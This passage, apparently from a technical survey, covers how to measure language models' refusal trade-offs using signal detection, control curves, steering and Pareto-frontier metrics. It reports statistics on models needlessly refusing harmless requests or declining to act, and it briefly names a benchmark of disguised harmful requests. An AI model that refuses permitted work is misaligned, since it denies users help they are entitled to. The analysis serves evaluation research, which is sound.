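| 0 | 8.2 | 70.0 | 1.92 | +0.43 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 74.2 | 1.97 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 92.0 | 2.31 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 38.6 | 98.0 | 2.34 | −0.88 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 99.7 | 2.35 | −1.57 |

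By step 10, discrimination had improved about as much as it did with the full mixture. Over the next ten steps, B more than tripled while $d'$ barely changed. In the smaller Qwen, B likewise rose from 15.7 to 37.8 between steps 10 and 20, while $d'$ stayed between 2.01 and 2.05. On this evidence, the collapse was almost entirely a shift in the threshold, and the helpful examples mainly limited that shift.

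### FLIPACT: computing the evidence by rule

Nobody can directly observe the strength of the evidence in a refusal benchmark. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIPACT, a test in which a rule computes that strength. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so a model has to consider the state of the room as well as what the tool does.

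The rule gives each state a number $v$, with the goal at zero, and gives each tool a direction $\delta$ and a strength $\mu$. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

$$\Delta U=|v|-|v+\delta\mu|$$

If a dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds two steps of moisture, $\Delta U$ is 2 and the right answer is yes. A dehumidifier that removes three steps takes the room to −5, so $\Delta U$ is −3 and the right answer is no. Language models annotated the tools' properties, but the rule determined all 1,880 answers.

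Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models these questions and fitted an S-shaped curve to how often each model said yes at each level of evidence:

$$P(\text{Yes})=\sigma\big(a(\Delta U-\tau)\big)$$

The slope $a$ measures sensitivity. The criterion $\tau$ is the amount of evidence at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and a positive value means the model needs too much evidence before it answers yes.

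Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. In Qwen3, the slope went from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion followed size much less closely, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had values of +2.18 and −1.10. Without reasoning, the researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of them were too reluctant.

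Some of the models' apparent reluctance to use the tool was only a preference for answering "No". The researchers tested for this by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" favored using it. The preference for "No" explained most or all of the reluctance in four of the 16 models. The other 12 were still reluctant after accounting for this preference.

### Moving the criterion on its own

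The researchers then tried to change the criterion without changing sensitivity, first by steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity while it generates a response. On When2Call, steering raised the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion $c$ from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points. All five models in the main experiment moved towards acting, but the effect in Qwen3.5-27B was no larger than that of a random direction.

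To make the change permanent, they trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies, a method they call criterion distillation. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. Each cell gives the slope, the criterion and the accuracy on unseen questions.

| Model | Before | Criterion distillation | Training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
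| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / +2.33 / 60% | 0.55 / −2.11 / 64% | 1.09 / −0.02 / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / +1.88 / 65% | 0.73 / +0.86 / 70% | 1.22 / +0.18 / 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 / +2.17 / 59% | 0.35 / +0.30 / 61% | 1.56 / −0.41 / 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 / +3.47 / 59% | 0.42 / +0.19 / 62% | 1.16 / +0.08 / 79% |

Criterion distillation made every model more likely to act, with no statistically significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy still rose by one to five points, because all four models had initially acted too rarely. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the models had become better at recognizing when to act. Training on the correct answers did increase sensitivity and brought the criterion close to zero, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

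The shift in criterion did carry over to six other benchmarks, where the distilled models became more ready to act in all 23 combinations that the researchers could score. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on cases that call for action and accuracy on cases that don't, rose where a model had been too reluctant to act. Where a model had been too ready, balanced accuracy fell or changed by less than its margin of error, and Mistral lost about ten points on one benchmark.

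Sensitivity may not have stayed the same. Mistral's slope fell by 0.17, more than a quarter of its starting value, with a standard error of 0.10. An equivalence test of sensitivity before and after distillation was inconclusive for Mistral and Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues also chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity close to its original value, so some of the stability came from that choice.

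Much of the shift on FLIPACT was towards the word "Yes". To test whether anything else carried over, the researchers trained two models to imitate copies that only favored "Yes". On two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, these models' readiness to act increased less than the distilled models' did. For Qwen3-8B, though, favoring "Yes" still produced half to three quarters of the distilled model's increase.

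### System prompts, temperature and new model versions

Developers can also change a model's behavior through its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family included vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with added instructions for uncertain cases. Ten of the models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

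The table gives partial $\eta^2$, the share of the variation left over by the other factors that each factor explains.

| Factor | Effect on $d'$ | Effect on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The prompts mainly changed how ready the models were to refuse. The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that favored answering and 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing, and it was lower with the latter in all 13 models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, lowering the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise H from 74% to 82% and B from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer prompts also led to more refusals, but they had no significant effect on $d'$.

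Prompt families had some effect on discrimination. Average $d'$ was 2.46 with prompts that favored answering and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. The direction of such differences varied by model, so a developer could not count on any one wording to improve discrimination.

A setting that looks like a threshold may also affect discrimination. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether raising it shifts only the criterion when models answer factual questions. Cacioli used the probability a model gave to its own answer as the measure of evidence. Higher temperatures shifted the criterion, but they also made that probability better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the models got fewer questions right.

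The two measures can also show what changed between versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents abstain when they should not act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, $d'$ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Because abstaining is the response of interest, a higher $c$ means the newer model was readier to act.

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, $d'$ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and $c$ from 0.13 to 0.47. These values imply that GPT-5.5 abstained in about 66% of the cases where it should have abstained and 9% of the cases where it should have acted, compared with 71% and 21% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 looks worse if we count only missed abstentions, but its higher $d'$ means it was better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

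### Unequal variances

All these calculations assume that the two distributions are normal and have the same spread. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, one pair of rates is not enough to test either assumption. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that in human detection experiments, internal evidence often varies more when a signal is present than when it is absent. Harmful prompts could likewise vary more than harmless ones. If so, a change in threshold alone would change $d'$, and a model could appear to discriminate better or worse when only its readiness to act had changed.

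Testing the assumption requires several operating points from the same model. A plot of $z(H)$ against $z(B)$ should give a straight line whose slope is the spread of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful ones. With equal spreads, the slope is 1 and $d'$ is about the same at every threshold. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applies this check to individual listeners and shows one whose data pass and one whose data clearly fail.

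Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, some as low as 0.52. Those conditions cover three fairly small models answering factual questions, so refusal may be different. Still, it is worth checking whether the Arabic results would survive a slope that low. *Imagery*, a paper on mental images and perception, gives a version of $d'$ for a slope of $s$:

$$d'_s=\frac{2}{1+s}\,\big[z(H)-s\,z(B)\big]$$

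With $s=0.6$, DPO changes sensitivity by −0.30 in ALLaM, −0.34 in Qwen 3B, −0.07 in Qwen 7B and +0.17 in Llama. The losses in ALLaM and Qwen 3B become larger, and Llama now appears to gain. DPO still moves Qwen 7B mostly along its curve, but whether it does the same to Llama depends on the value assumed for $s$.

The runs on refusals alone provide a rough check of whether the spreads are equal for the Qwen models. Between steps 10 and 20, the slope was about 1.03 for the larger model and 0.97 for the smaller one, both consistent with equal spreads. This is weaker evidence than moving the threshold of a fixed model would give, because training was changing the models between those steps.

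### Rates near 0% and 100%

$z$ is infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts before calculating each rate. Stanislaw and Todorov report that it works reasonably well and that its advocates recommend using it even when no rate is extreme.

The correction can still produce a misleading $d'$. A model that refuses everything does not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so its $d'$ should be zero. On the Arabic test set, however, its corrected $d'$ is −0.56, only because there are far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. For ALLaM and Llama after their collapse, the plain refusal rates are more informative.

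Perfect scores have a similar problem. A model that makes no mistakes on 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests gets a corrected $d'$ of 3.57. Doubling the number of both kinds of request raises this to 4.14, although the model is no better. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost, so the resulting values of 4.08, 3.14 and 2.88 are a poor basis for ranking the three models.

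Even with a large test set, $d'$ is unstable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. At step 20, Qwen 7B failed to refuse four harmful prompts, which gave it an H of 99.7%. If it had failed to refuse only two, its $d'$ would have been 2.55 instead of 2.35.

### Dependence on the test prompts

$d'$ depends on both the model and the prompts, because easier prompts give distributions that overlap less. Before any training, Fanar had a $d'$ of 1.23 on the main Arabic test set and 3.07 on a separate set of 730 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic. When Zbib and colleagues converted those 730 prompts to Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters, Fanar's $d'$ fell to 1.68 and Qwen 7B's fell from 2.96 to 0.86. These differences are much larger than any change in $d'$ that DPO produced in the four models in the table.

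The criterion depends on the prompts too. It is the distance between the model's threshold and the midpoint of the two distributions, so replacing ordinary harmless prompts with borderline ones changes the criterion even if the threshold stays where it was. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT partly to avoid this problem by fixing the zero point for every model. Yet models' criteria on FLIPACT and When2Call were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), so a fixed zero point does not make the criterion a general trait of the model. Both measures are most useful for comparing versions of one model on identical prompts.

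### More than two ways to respond

Signal detection theory in this form needs two kinds of case and two possible responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into refusals and non-refusals, and counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals. About a third of all responses were clarifying questions, and prompts that asked for clarification raised their share from 32.3% to 47.4%. If a model answers an unsafe request with a clarifying question instead of a refusal, its measured H falls even though it has done no harm. The labels are also uncertain. In a small sample, a human rater agreed with only 68.6% of them, and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

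The persuasion experiments by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues show how a third response, refusing to answer, can distort $d'$. If adopting a right answer counts as a hit and losing a right answer counts as a false alarm, balanced training raises $d'$ from 0.41 to 1.34 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests that it improved discrimination. Training only to resist persuasion gives −1.08, which would normally mean that the model accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. But some models with that training refused to answer, which counts as a failure in both tests, so the negative value does not measure how well the model judged its partner's arguments.

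Sorting responses into only two categories can also hide an improvement. The 8-billion-parameter When2Call model improved mainly in choosing the right alternative to a tool call, which a $d'$ for calling or not calling would not measure. Failures such as redundant citations and inaccurate answers do not share a threshold, so no single $d'$ and $c$ can describe the trade-off between them.

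## Comparing a model with controls at the same operating point

Where $d'$ does not apply, a developer can still find out by experiment which combinations of failure rates the old model could have reached. The control-curve test works like this:

1. Take a baseline without the new method and turn a simple knob on it, such as a decoding setting or the choice of training data, that trades one failure for the other.
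2. Measure both failures at several settings. The points form the control curve.
3. Find the point on the curve that matches the new model on one failure, and compare the two on the other.

The new method counts as an improvement only if it lies beyond the curve.

### Effective faithfulness in summarization

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) gave the clearest statement of the test in *Faithful or Extractive?*, which predates today's chat models. They studied models that summarize articles and sometimes add claims the article does not support. A model can easily avoid such errors by copying the article's words, but this defeats the purpose of a model meant to rephrase. Several earlier papers had reported more faithful summaries without reporting how much their models copied.

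The researchers measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the article. One of their datasets, Gigaword, has about four million news sentences with headlines. They split these examples into quarters by the headline's coverage and fine-tuned a copy of BART, a 406-million-parameter model, on each quarter. The training did not target faithfulness, so the four models show how much faithfulness a model can gain from copying alone. A fifth copy, trained on all the data, was the baseline. Three people judged each of 200 summaries per model.

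Effective faithfulness is a system's faithfulness minus that of a control with the same coverage. The last two columns show estimates of it based on linear interpolation between the four quarter models.

| System | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Control at that coverage (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter (least copying) | 50.3 | 71.8 | | |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | | |
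| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | | |
| Fourth quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 | | |
| Baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops training examples with unusually high loss. DAE trains only on the words that an error detector marks as supported by the article. They seem to improve faithfulness over the baseline by 3.8 and 3.0 points, respectively, but both also copy more from the article, and neither beats the control. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE was above the control's curve and Loss Truncation was again below it.

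The control, the third-quarter model, copied less than the baseline and was more faithful, although it had only about a quarter of the data. It also dominated DAE. The baseline was a weak comparison, like Fanar before its refusal training, and a better choice of training data was enough to beat it.

In the selector, which is Ladhak and colleagues' own method, all four quarter models write a summary. A classifier trained on the human judgements then picks the summary with the least copying among those it rates as faithful. With five other classifier thresholds, the selector also scored above the estimated curve, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. Choosing among the same summaries using human judgements instead of the classifier gave 98.0% faithfulness at 63.6% coverage, so a better classifier could gain much more.

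With 200 summaries per system, each faithfulness score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points, so Loss Truncation and DAE could well lie on the curve, and the selector's lead at any one setting may be due to sampling error. The selector also has to run four models for every summary, which the curve doesn't account for.

### Mixing two models at random

The simplest control needs no training at all. Suppose one model has failure rates $a_1$ and $b_1$ and another has $a_2$ and $b_2$. If a system sends each query to the second model with probability $\lambda$, its expected failure rates are:

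$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_1+\lambda a_2,\qquad b=(1-\lambda)\,b_1+\lambda b_2$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 moves the system along the straight line between the two models, so every point on that line is attainable.

If a cautious model misses 4% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, and a permissive model misses 20% and refuses 6%, sending half the queries to each gives a miss rate of 12% and a refusal rate of 18%. A new model that misses 11% and refuses 19% does not dominate this mixture, because its miss rate is a point lower but its refusal rate is a point higher. The fairer comparison is with a mixture that also misses 11%. Sending 43.75% of queries to the permissive model gives that miss rate and a refusal rate of 19.5%. The new model's refusal rate is half a point lower, which is less than the standard error of a refusal rate measured on a thousand prompts. If the new model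 refused 15% instead, it would be ahead by 4.5 points and would clearly beat the mixture.

One control mixes the original model with a program that refuses everything, so that a random share of requests is refused. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a small reasoning model with two safety-tuned versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Refusing a random 40% of all requests would have raised the original's rate to about 41% and prevented 40% of its harmful answers. Safety training that causes that many needless refusals is therefore better than random refusal only if it prevents more than 40% of harmful answers.

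A coin is easy to beat because it ignores the prompt. The new model, with failure rates of 11% and 15%, has a $d'$ of 2.26, while the cautious and permissive models have 2.28 and 2.40. If those two differ mainly in their thresholds, an intermediate threshold would do at least as well as the new model.

In the Arabic refusal experiments, a random mixture of Qwen 7B before and after SFT, with the same benign refusal rate as the DPO model, would refuse 81.7% of harmful prompts. The DPO model refuses nearly eight points more, although DPO did little more than move the model along its SFT threshold curve. A method has failed if it loses to random mixing, but it also needs to be tested against a better control, such as varying the SFT model's threshold.

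Random mixing is also a poor design for a real service. Anyone who can resend a harmful request will eventually reach the permissive model.

### Steering strength

Steering gives finer control because the model still responds to each prompt. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as declining to write hate speech, pointing out that an AI has no body, or saying that a request is incomplete. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. The table shows the range across all 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B.

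| Strength | Refused when it should (%) | Refused when it should not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97 | 20–29 |
| 30 | 91–99 | 38–82 |
| 60 | 94–100 | 47–100 |
| 100 | 98–100 | 88–100 |

At a strength of 30, the directions produce needless refusal rates from 38% to 82%. Most of that spread comes from how quickly each direction takes effect. Six of the directions reach a needless refusal rate between 65% and 71% at some strength, and at those settings they all refuse 95% to 100% of the prompts they should. With 100 prompts of each kind, that difference is very small. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as the same control, and that the choice of direction mainly changes how a refusal sounds. Anyone who tested a single new direction at a single strength could easily have mistaken a different point on the same trade-off curve for a better method.

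The starting point of the curve is less reliable. The researchers built the test set from equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model had handled rightly and wrongly, so it should refuse exactly half of each kind of prompt. However, the unsteered Llama model refused 44% and 26%. In Gemma, even the weakest steering appears to improve on 50% for both kinds, although a push towards refusal is unlikely to reduce needless refusals. Selecting prompts by the baseline's mistakes puts the baseline at a disadvantage, since almost any change to a model will fix some of those mistakes by chance. A control curve needs prompts chosen without looking at the baseline's errors.

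### Weight interpolation

Researchers can also blend two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, used DPO to train one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averaged their parameters in different proportions. This gave a smooth range of trade-offs from only two training runs.

The table uses prompts from AlpacaEval. Each cell gives a helpfulness score, where higher is better, and a harm score, where lower is better. The random mixture is the average of the first two rows, which is the expected result of choosing between them with a fair coin flip.

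| Model | Llama 1 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 3.93 / −11.18 | 3.70 / −11.12 | 6.71 / −10.69 |
| DPO for harmlessness | 3.11 / −11.49 | 2.21 / −11.24 | 7.66 / −10.42 |
| Random mixture | 3.52 / −11.34 | 2.96 / −11.18 | 7.19 / −10.56 |
| Averaged parameters | 3.01 / −11.15 | 2.83 / −11.02 | 7.39 / −10.80 |
| PEO | 13.11 / −12.37 | 12.06 / −12.24 | 8.72 / −11.23 |

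Averaging the parameters did worse than the coin-flip control for both Llama models and better for Mistral. Liu similarly finds that averaging gives flexible trade-offs but no further improvement.

PEO also extrapolates beyond the average. Suppose a parameter is 1.0 before DPO, 1.2 in the helpful model and 0.9 in the harmless one. The even average is 1.05. PEO then adds more of each change. If it adds both again in full (+0.2 and −0.1), the result is 1.15. The extrapolated models scored far better than the averaged ones, though not on every measure. On another set of prompts, from Vicuna, the Llama 1 model trained for harmlessness had a better harm score than PEO (−15.84 against −15.30).

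The comparison lacks a control for the overall amount of change. Extrapolation amplifies whatever DPO changed, but Liu did not amplify the two DPO models separately or train them with a smaller $\beta$, which also lets a model move further from its reference. The curve of averaged models controls only for the balance between the two goals. Liu also appears to have used the same two scoring models to search for PEO's settings, so the jump in helpfulness from 4 to 13 could partly reflect responses that exploit the scorers.

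### Data weighting

The weight that training gives to one part of the data is a setting closer to the rejected mix. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model's answers worse on unrelated subjects too. They wanted the model to learn the bad medical behavior without that wider damage, an artificial goal in which the bad behavior stands in for a trait that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of good general behavior to prevent the damage.

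Adding these examples to the training data made general behavior slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Varying the weight therefore traces a control curve. The two methods that improved most on this curve were DPO on pairs of good and bad general responses, with the total number of samples held equal, and a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities on the good examples.

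One reader objected that if the original model wrote the good examples, such a penalty should have the same effect as a larger share of those examples, so both should lie on the same curve. The measured gap suggests that they don't, perhaps because the penalty compares whole probability distributions instead of single written answers. The gap could also mean that the good examples came from elsewhere and taught the model something unintended.

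In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. This time, gradient projection gave the best trade-off. It removes the part of each training step that would affect the examples of good behavior. Because it has no obvious setting to vary, it produced a single point rather than a curve like the other methods. A single point can still lie beyond a control curve, but with six training seeds per method, the error ranges were too wide to be confident that this one did.

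### CriticGPT

OpenAI applied nearly the whole test in 2024 to a model that reviews code. A reviewer that makes more comments finds more real bugs but also reports more invented or trivial ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning and then controlled this trade-off while the model was generating text. For each program, a search produced 28 candidate reviews and kept the one with the highest value of:

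$$\text{reward-model score}+k\times\text{number of comments}$$

Suppose one review scores 3.0 with two comments and another scores 2.4 with five. Adding $k=0.1$ per comment gives totals of 3.2 and 2.9, so the shorter review ranks higher. With $k=0.3$ the totals are 3.6 and 3.9, so the longer one does. CriticGPT was run with four values of $k$, and its reviews averaged from two comments to five depending on the value. This gave a curve of missed bugs against false alarms without retraining.

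The researchers also ran the same search, with the same reward model, on ordinary ChatGPT, a control that most studies lack. The search made ChatGPT's reviews more thorough, but no setting reduced its false alarms to CriticGPT's lowest levels. ChatGPT's reviews averaged at least four comments, so no setting could match part of CriticGPT's curve.

Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT alone would have been confusing. On bugs that people had previously found in ChatGPT's code, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, because its training had made it more conservative. McAleese and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT had received much more training. Compared with a control version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount, CriticGPT missed fewer bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

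People who edited CriticGPT's reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT and reported fewer invented bugs. Together, they achieved a better trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs than any of the models alone, but this required human time.

### Laboratory claims about refusal

AI companies often report that a new model both complies with fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. An early prominent example is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes training the o1 reasoning model on the text of the company's safety rules and teaching it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, and on the harmless prompts of XSTest. It reported a "Pareto improvement" on both kinds of error.

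The announcement shows no control curve. If o1 is better on both rates, a change in how readily it refuses cannot explain the improvement, but a weak baseline could, as in the example of the third-quarter summarizer. The cause is also unclear, since o1 differs from the other models in general ability and in reasoning before it answers. A version of o1 with conventional safety training would have been a much better control.

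OpenAI trained such a control for its next method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The two models were meant to differ only in their safety training. The control learned when to refuse, while the new model learned to give as much help as the safety rules allow. The new model's reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might earn 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe partial answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

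In a test on 2,000 prompts, many about illicit behavior, human reviewers compared the two models and also compared OpenAI's released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety rules.

| Model | Rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85 | 32 |
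| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90 | 56 |

The matched pair is good evidence that the training method caused the difference. Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave broadly similar results. Safety improved on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and stayed about the same on the others, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior. When the new model failed, its answers tended to be less dangerous.

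Still, the comparison has only one operating point for each method. The largest gain in the automated helpfulness score, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety information 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative 3. A system prompt telling the refusal-trained model to suggest a safe alternative whenever it refused might have produced much of this gain, but the comparison doesn't include that control. The automated score also leaves out unsafe responses, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different prompts, although the human comparison avoids this problem.

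OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra again reports a Pareto improvement in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals, this time over GPT-5.6 Sol. It links the gains to challenging requests from real use and from people deliberately trying to provoke failures. Like o3 and GPT-5, these are two product releases, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a training method. If the requests were chosen because earlier models handled them badly, the comparison would also be biased against GPT-5.6 Sol, as it was against the unsteered models in the steering study. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on a fresh sample of requests under several system prompts, from strict to lenient and with an instruction to offer alternatives, would give a control curve without further training.

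## Summarising a whole frontier in numbers

Running one model under several system prompts gives a set of operating points. Researchers in multi-objective alignment produce such sets deliberately, because they want a model, or a family of models, that can strike any balance between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They often compare methods by reducing each set to one number.

### Tracing a frontier with weights

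Most methods start from a weighted sum. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are a model's average scores on two goals, training maximizes $wf_1+(1-w)f_2$ for some weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and changing $w$ gives a different trade-off. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compare several ways to cover many weights:

- Train a separate model for each weight. Covering 11 weights took 102 GPU-hours in their tests.
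- Train one model for each goal and blend them, for example by averaging their parameters. This took about 19 GPU-hours.
- Train a single model that reads the weight from its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their own method, MAESTRO, took 9 GPU-hours.

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points on the frontier. Suppose a model with a $d'$ of 2 sets its refusal threshold to minimize $w$ times its rate of missed refusals plus $1-w$ times its rate of needless ones. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the rate of needless refusals from 16% to 21%, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves that rate from 54% to 100%. A sweep over a few round weights can therefore leave much of the frontier unmeasured. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) estimates how fast the point moves as the weight changes, then chooses weights that space the points evenly.

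### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.65, 0.65) on two measures, where higher is better. None dominates another, but no weighted sum of the two scores ranks the balanced model first. With weights that add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.65, while the better of the two specialists always has at least 0.7. The balanced model lies where the frontier curves inward, below the straight line between the specialists, and a weighted sum never ranks a model there first.

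One alternative is Chebyshev scalarization, which *Divide and Learn* (2026) uses for trade-offs of this shape. It sets an ideal point $z$ and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from it:

$$\max_i\; w_i\,|f_i-z_i|$$

With the ideal at (0.9, 0.9) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.2 for each specialist and 0.125 for the balanced model, so this rule selects the balanced one.

Developers can also optimize one score while requiring a minimum on the others. Zbib and colleagues did this when they picked the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) based a training method on the same idea in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. In a toy problem with a known frontier, they found that DPO missed large parts of the frontier whether the labels came from one goal, a weighted sum of both goals, or only pairs on which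 the goals agreed.

The gap in weighted sums may matter less for language models than it first appears. Choosing between the two specialists at random gives average scores of (0.7, 0.7), which dominate the balanced model's scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, apart from complications with ties, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random. They can miss some if policies must be deterministic. Jiang and colleagues similarly show that sweeping the weight reaches the whole frontier in an idealized form of training that penalizes moving away from the reference model. Both results assume that training finds the best model for each weight, which real training may not do.

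A weighted sum can leave a gap in the frontier when someone has to choose from a fixed list, such as a set of training examples. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a subset of a preference dataset. The subset's frontier curved inward in one region, and a weighted sum picked no training examples from that region. The full dataset's frontier, however, curved outward.

### Hypervolume

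Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of points dominates, counted from a fixed reference point $r$. With two scores it is an area:

$$HV(S)=\text{area}\Big(\bigcup_{p\in S}[r,p]\Big)$$

Here $[r,p]$ is the rectangle with $r$ and $p$ at opposite corners. As Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) explain in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, a set that strictly dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. However, a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance.

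With the reference at zero, each specialist's rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The two rectangles share a square of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they cover 0.65. Adding a new model at (0.7, 0.7) raises the hypervolume to 0.69. But choosing between the specialists by coin flip already gives average scores of (0.7, 0.7), so hypervolume can rise without the frontier moving outward. Counting every random mixture of the specialists gives a hypervolume of 0.73, and a fair comparison would include the baseline's mixtures.

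Hypervolume can also rise just because someone measures the same model at more settings. After SFT, the Arabic study's Qwen 7B had a B of 18.6% and an H of 92.4%, so it answered 81.4% of harmless prompts and refused 92.4% of harmful ones. That single point has a hypervolume of 0.814 × 0.924 = 0.75. Under the equal-variance model, the SFT model's whole threshold curve has a hypervolume of 0.95. The DPO model's single point has a hypervolume of 0.77, slightly more than the SFT model's single point, although it lies almost on the same curve.

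The reference point can decide which set wins. With the reference at zero, the two specialists beat the single model at (0.7, 0.7), 0.65 to 0.49. With the reference at (0.5, 0.5), they lose, 0 to 0.04, because neither exceeds the reference on both scores.

For example, *APEX* (2026) trained an image generator for legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion and aesthetics, and computed each model's hypervolume with the untrained generator's scores as the reference point. Training for text alone raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and improved the preference score. However, the distortion score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32, so the hypervolume was zero. The last column shows the hypervolumes recalculated from the published scores with the reference point at zero.

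| Training | Reference at untrained model (×10⁻⁵) | Reference at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.00 | 0.343 |
| Human preference only | 1.11 | 0.312 |
| All four goals, fixed weights | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| All four goals, APEX | 4.49 | 0.385 |

Moving the reference reverses the order of the two single-goal models and shrinks APEX's lead over fixed weights from elevenfold to 8%.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common convention of putting the reference point slightly below the worst scores on the frontier. Lee and colleagues put it slightly below the lowest scores of any method in their comparison, so adding a weak method could change how the others rank. Failure rates have a natural fixed reference point at 100%.

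### ParetoHqD and collapsed text

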